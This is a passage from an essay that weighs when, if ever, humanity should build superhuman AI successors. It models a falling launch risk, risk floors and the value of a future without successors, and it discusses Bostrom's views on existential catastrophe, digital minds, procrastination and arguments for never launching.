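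People who think that delay loses nothing should also favor building AI successors eventually. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, a 20% risk would fall to about one in seven billion after 200 years. No date is best, because waiting longer always lowers the risk further, but almost any date that late is good, and all of them are better than never building successors.

A milder version of the problem arises if the world becomes safer while people wait. Suppose medicine and peace treaties cut background risk by 15% a year while researchers cut launch risk by 10%. The launch risk people should accept then falls faster than the actual launch risk, so they never reach it. But galaxies would go on moving out of reach even in a perfectly safe world, so on the total view *k* never falls below about one in five billion. That is far too little to justify hurrying, but enough that people would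 eventually stop waiting.

### When the risk stops falling

The risk of failure may never approach zero. Perhaps any mind far cleverer than its makers has a 5% chance of ending in disaster, however much research is done. Suppose the risk above this 5% floor falls by 10% a year. Starting from a total risk of 20%, with a *k* of 0.1%, people should wait about 27 years, instead of 29 without the floor, and launch at a risk of about 6%. With a *k* of one in a billion, they should wait about 158 years and launch at 5%. The floor hardly changes the launch date, but it makes the launch much more dangerous.

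People should never build AI successors if, even at the lowest risk of failure they can reach, launching is worth less than a future without successors. Let *w* be the value of that future as a fraction of the value of the good outcome. If failure is worth nothing, people should never launch when the lowest risk they can reach is above 1 − *w*. Bostrom's 97% threshold is an example. Assuming that people now alive have 40 years left without AI and 1,400 after a successful launch, *w* is 40/1,400, or about 3%.

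Binder leaves out futures worse than extinction, but including them changes the answer a great deal. The table shows the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching, assuming that safety has stopped improving.

| Value of a future without successors (*w*) | Failure half as good as success | Failure worth nothing | Failure as bad as success is good | Failure nine times as bad as success is good |
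|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | launch at any risk | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

A total utilitarian who thinks humanity would soon die out without successors belongs in the first row. If failure is worth nothing, this person should launch even at a 99% risk of extinction, provided the risk will never fall. Few people would accept that, and those who object to fanaticism will see it as another example. Someone in the last row thinks people could have nine tenths of what matters without any successor. For them, a 20% risk that nobody could reduce would be a good reason never to launch, unless the failed successor would be worth at least half as much as the intended one.

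Much of the disagreement about "never" is therefore about *w*. People who say they will never accept a handover may think that a human future is nearly as good as any future could be, without having an unusual view about failure risk.

### Why Bostrom counts permanent abstention as a catastrophe

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) divides existential catastrophes into four classes. Humanity could go extinct early. It could survive but never reach technological maturity, meaning something close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. It could reach maturity in a way that wastes most of its potential, for example by letting unconscious machines replace it. Or it could reach maturity with good prospects and be ruined afterwards.

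A complete and lasting renunciation of advanced AI might belong to the second class, permanent stagnation. One of Bostrom's examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He calls this a catastrophe even if nobody dies early and people are content, because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives, and permanent stagnation would prevent almost all of them. In a later interview with UnHerd, he said that a surveillance state nobody could overthrow would also count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough. Shortly after his 2014 book on superintelligence made him known for his warnings, he told IBTimes UK that it would be a "great tragedy" if human-level AI were never developed.

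Bostrom's definition leaves more room for never building AI successors than this suggests. According to a note in the 2012 paper, a mature civilization doesn't have to use every technology, as long as it could easily build them if it chose. So a civilization could be mature even if it knew how to make artificial successors and never made them. Whether that was a catastrophe would depend on what it did instead. It would have wasted little if it settled the galaxies and filled them with good lives, but Bostrom would probably say it had wasted nearly everything if it stayed on one planet.

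Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in flight. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for years and drift through space for much longer, but in mid-air it has to keep burning fuel. If the crew use only enough to hover, they will eventually crash. He therefore advises aiming for a safe path rather than just a state that can last a little longer.

The rocket comparison assumes that humanity has already left the launch pad. People who think the present danger comes almost entirely from AI would disagree, and would say that a world without superhuman AI could go on for a very long time. As Bostrom says, wind and weather eventually destroy even a rocket on the pad, but that is a reason to launch some day, not necessarily soon.

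### What renouncing digital minds would lose

In a 2003 paper arguing that safety outweighs speed, Bostrom estimated the lives lost per second of delay. His estimates indicate the stakes on the total view. A settled supercluster could support about 10¹³ biological lives for each second of its existence, or about 10²⁹ if the minds ran on computers. Before rounding, the second estimate is a thousand trillion times the first.

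If digital lives are as good as ours, a humanity that never created them would achieve only a thousand-trillionth of the possible total, even if it settled every star it could reach. If it also stayed on Earth, it would achieve far less. Bostrom estimates that a billion people living on Earth for another billion years would amount to 10¹⁶ lives, which the biological supercluster would match in under twenty minutes. On the total view, *w* is practically zero in both cases.

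However, these figures count simulated human minds, not AI successors. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists emulations of human brains separately from entirely artificial minds. A civilization could forbid artificial minds but allow emulations, and its descendants could then fill computers around every star with people whose memories and characters began in human brains. On a simple count of lives, it would lose nothing. The 10²⁹ figure therefore supports creating digital minds, but it supports creating AI successors only if digital humans are impossible or much worse.

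A mind designed from scratch might need less energy than a copied brain, or enjoy its life more. If designed minds produced ten times as much welfare as copied brains from the same starlight, refusing to create them would lose nine tenths of the possible welfare, which someone who maximizes welfare would still consider an enormous loss.

Copied minds might also be hard to make without superhuman AI, and they could become very different from us once they started editing themselves. Their makers would face a launch risk of their own. But if a copy works as well as the original, there is less reason than with an artificial mind to wonder whether it feels anything or can love its friends, although someone who doubts that any computer can be conscious will doubt the copy too.

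### Putting off the launch every time

People who know they should launch some day may still never do it. One reason is hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving what is about to happen far more weight than anything later, while treating two distant dates almost alike. Bostrom's example is a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. A constant discount rate explains the delay less well, because Bostrom calculates that it would have to be around 50% a minute, a rate nobody applies to anything else.

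Suppose the danger and upheaval of a launch cause a loss of 10 points in the year it happens, and each year of delay adds a point to that loss. An official who weighs all years equally compares 10 now with 11 next year and launches. An official who counts anything after this year at half its value compares 10 with 5.5 and sincerely plans to launch next year. When next year comes, the loss from launching is immediate again, so she again plans to launch the following year.

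Bostrom also suggests that postponement could become endless if healthy officials succeed one another and each prefers to wait a few decades. Under the stopping rule, this would lengthen the wait but not make it endless. If each official has a 0.4% chance of dying in a given year and cares only about that, they should launch when the risk falls to about 4%, which takes roughly 16 years from a starting risk of 20%. As long as research continues, each new group inherits a lower risk and has less reason to wait than the one before.

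Officials could guard against procrastination by committing in advance to a level of risk instead of a date, but they would have to know when they had reached it. On the total view with no background risk, that level is about one in 100 million, and nobody could honestly certify that the risk was that low. As Bostrom points out in his 2012 paper, if a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100 million, the chance that the calculation contains a hidden mistake is probably much larger.

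A more realistic standard, such as a 1% risk, might be possible to check, though it would be very hard. On the total view, it would mean launching more than a century too early and losing an average of 1% of the entire future. Total utilitarians must therefore choose between a standard that is too lax and one that nobody can verify. An official who wanted to wait another year could always correctly say that the evidence was not yet good enough. This seems more likely than hyperbolic discounting to result in never building successors, because it doesn't require anyone to be irrational.

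### Accepting "never" for other reasons

Some people would be content with a future with no successors and only a modest number of humans. Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman as an exception to the general agreement about existential risk. Lenman argued that it largely doesn't matter when humanity goes extinct, as long as it doesn't happen too soon. Someone with this view has no reason to regret that trillions of lives never begin, and may see no point in risking a catastrophe to create them.

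The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, gives a more hopeful reason. He thinks people owe loyalty to something they build together over many generations, which he calls "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". He has in mind the pursuit of knowledge and justice, particular artistic and cultural traditions, and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Because he cares about continuity, a future in which people's traditions ended would not continue that project, even if it contained any number of happy but unrelated minds. His view gives a strong reason to avoid building the wrong successor, but it doesn't obviously give a reason to build one at all.

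Adams's view doesn't straightforwardly support a permanent ban. He counts potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding among the things people should carry on, and a regime that blocked research forever would cut some of them short. His view also doesn't exclude every successor. If artificial minds grew up in human traditions and took them further, some people would see them as a new generation, as Barnett does.

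People who hold the person-affecting view can also accept that nobody loses anything if digital minds never exist. But if AI would cure ageing, they have the most to lose from giving it up altogether, since their *w* is only about 3%. They could more easily accept never building it if ordinary medicine cured ageing instead. Even if medicine gave everyone another 200 years, *w* would rise only to about 14%, and they should still prefer a quite dangerous launch to none, at least if they care only about how long they live.

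A defender of "never" might also appeal to democracy. If most people, after careful discussion, don't want minds that could replace them, that is a reason not to build them, regardless of total future welfare. Total utilitarians will answer that this leaves out the potential AI minds, which have the most at stake.

Bostrom's remedy for such disagreements is to keep options open. He admits that we may be confused about what is valuable, and imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it likes. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked wonderful and turned out to be dismal. That is a good reason to delay any handover that people could not reverse. It is also a reason against a ban that later generations could not lift, which might happen if its enforcers became too powerful to remove. If a generation refuses to build successors but leaves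 later generations free to reconsider, it has only chosen a longer delay.
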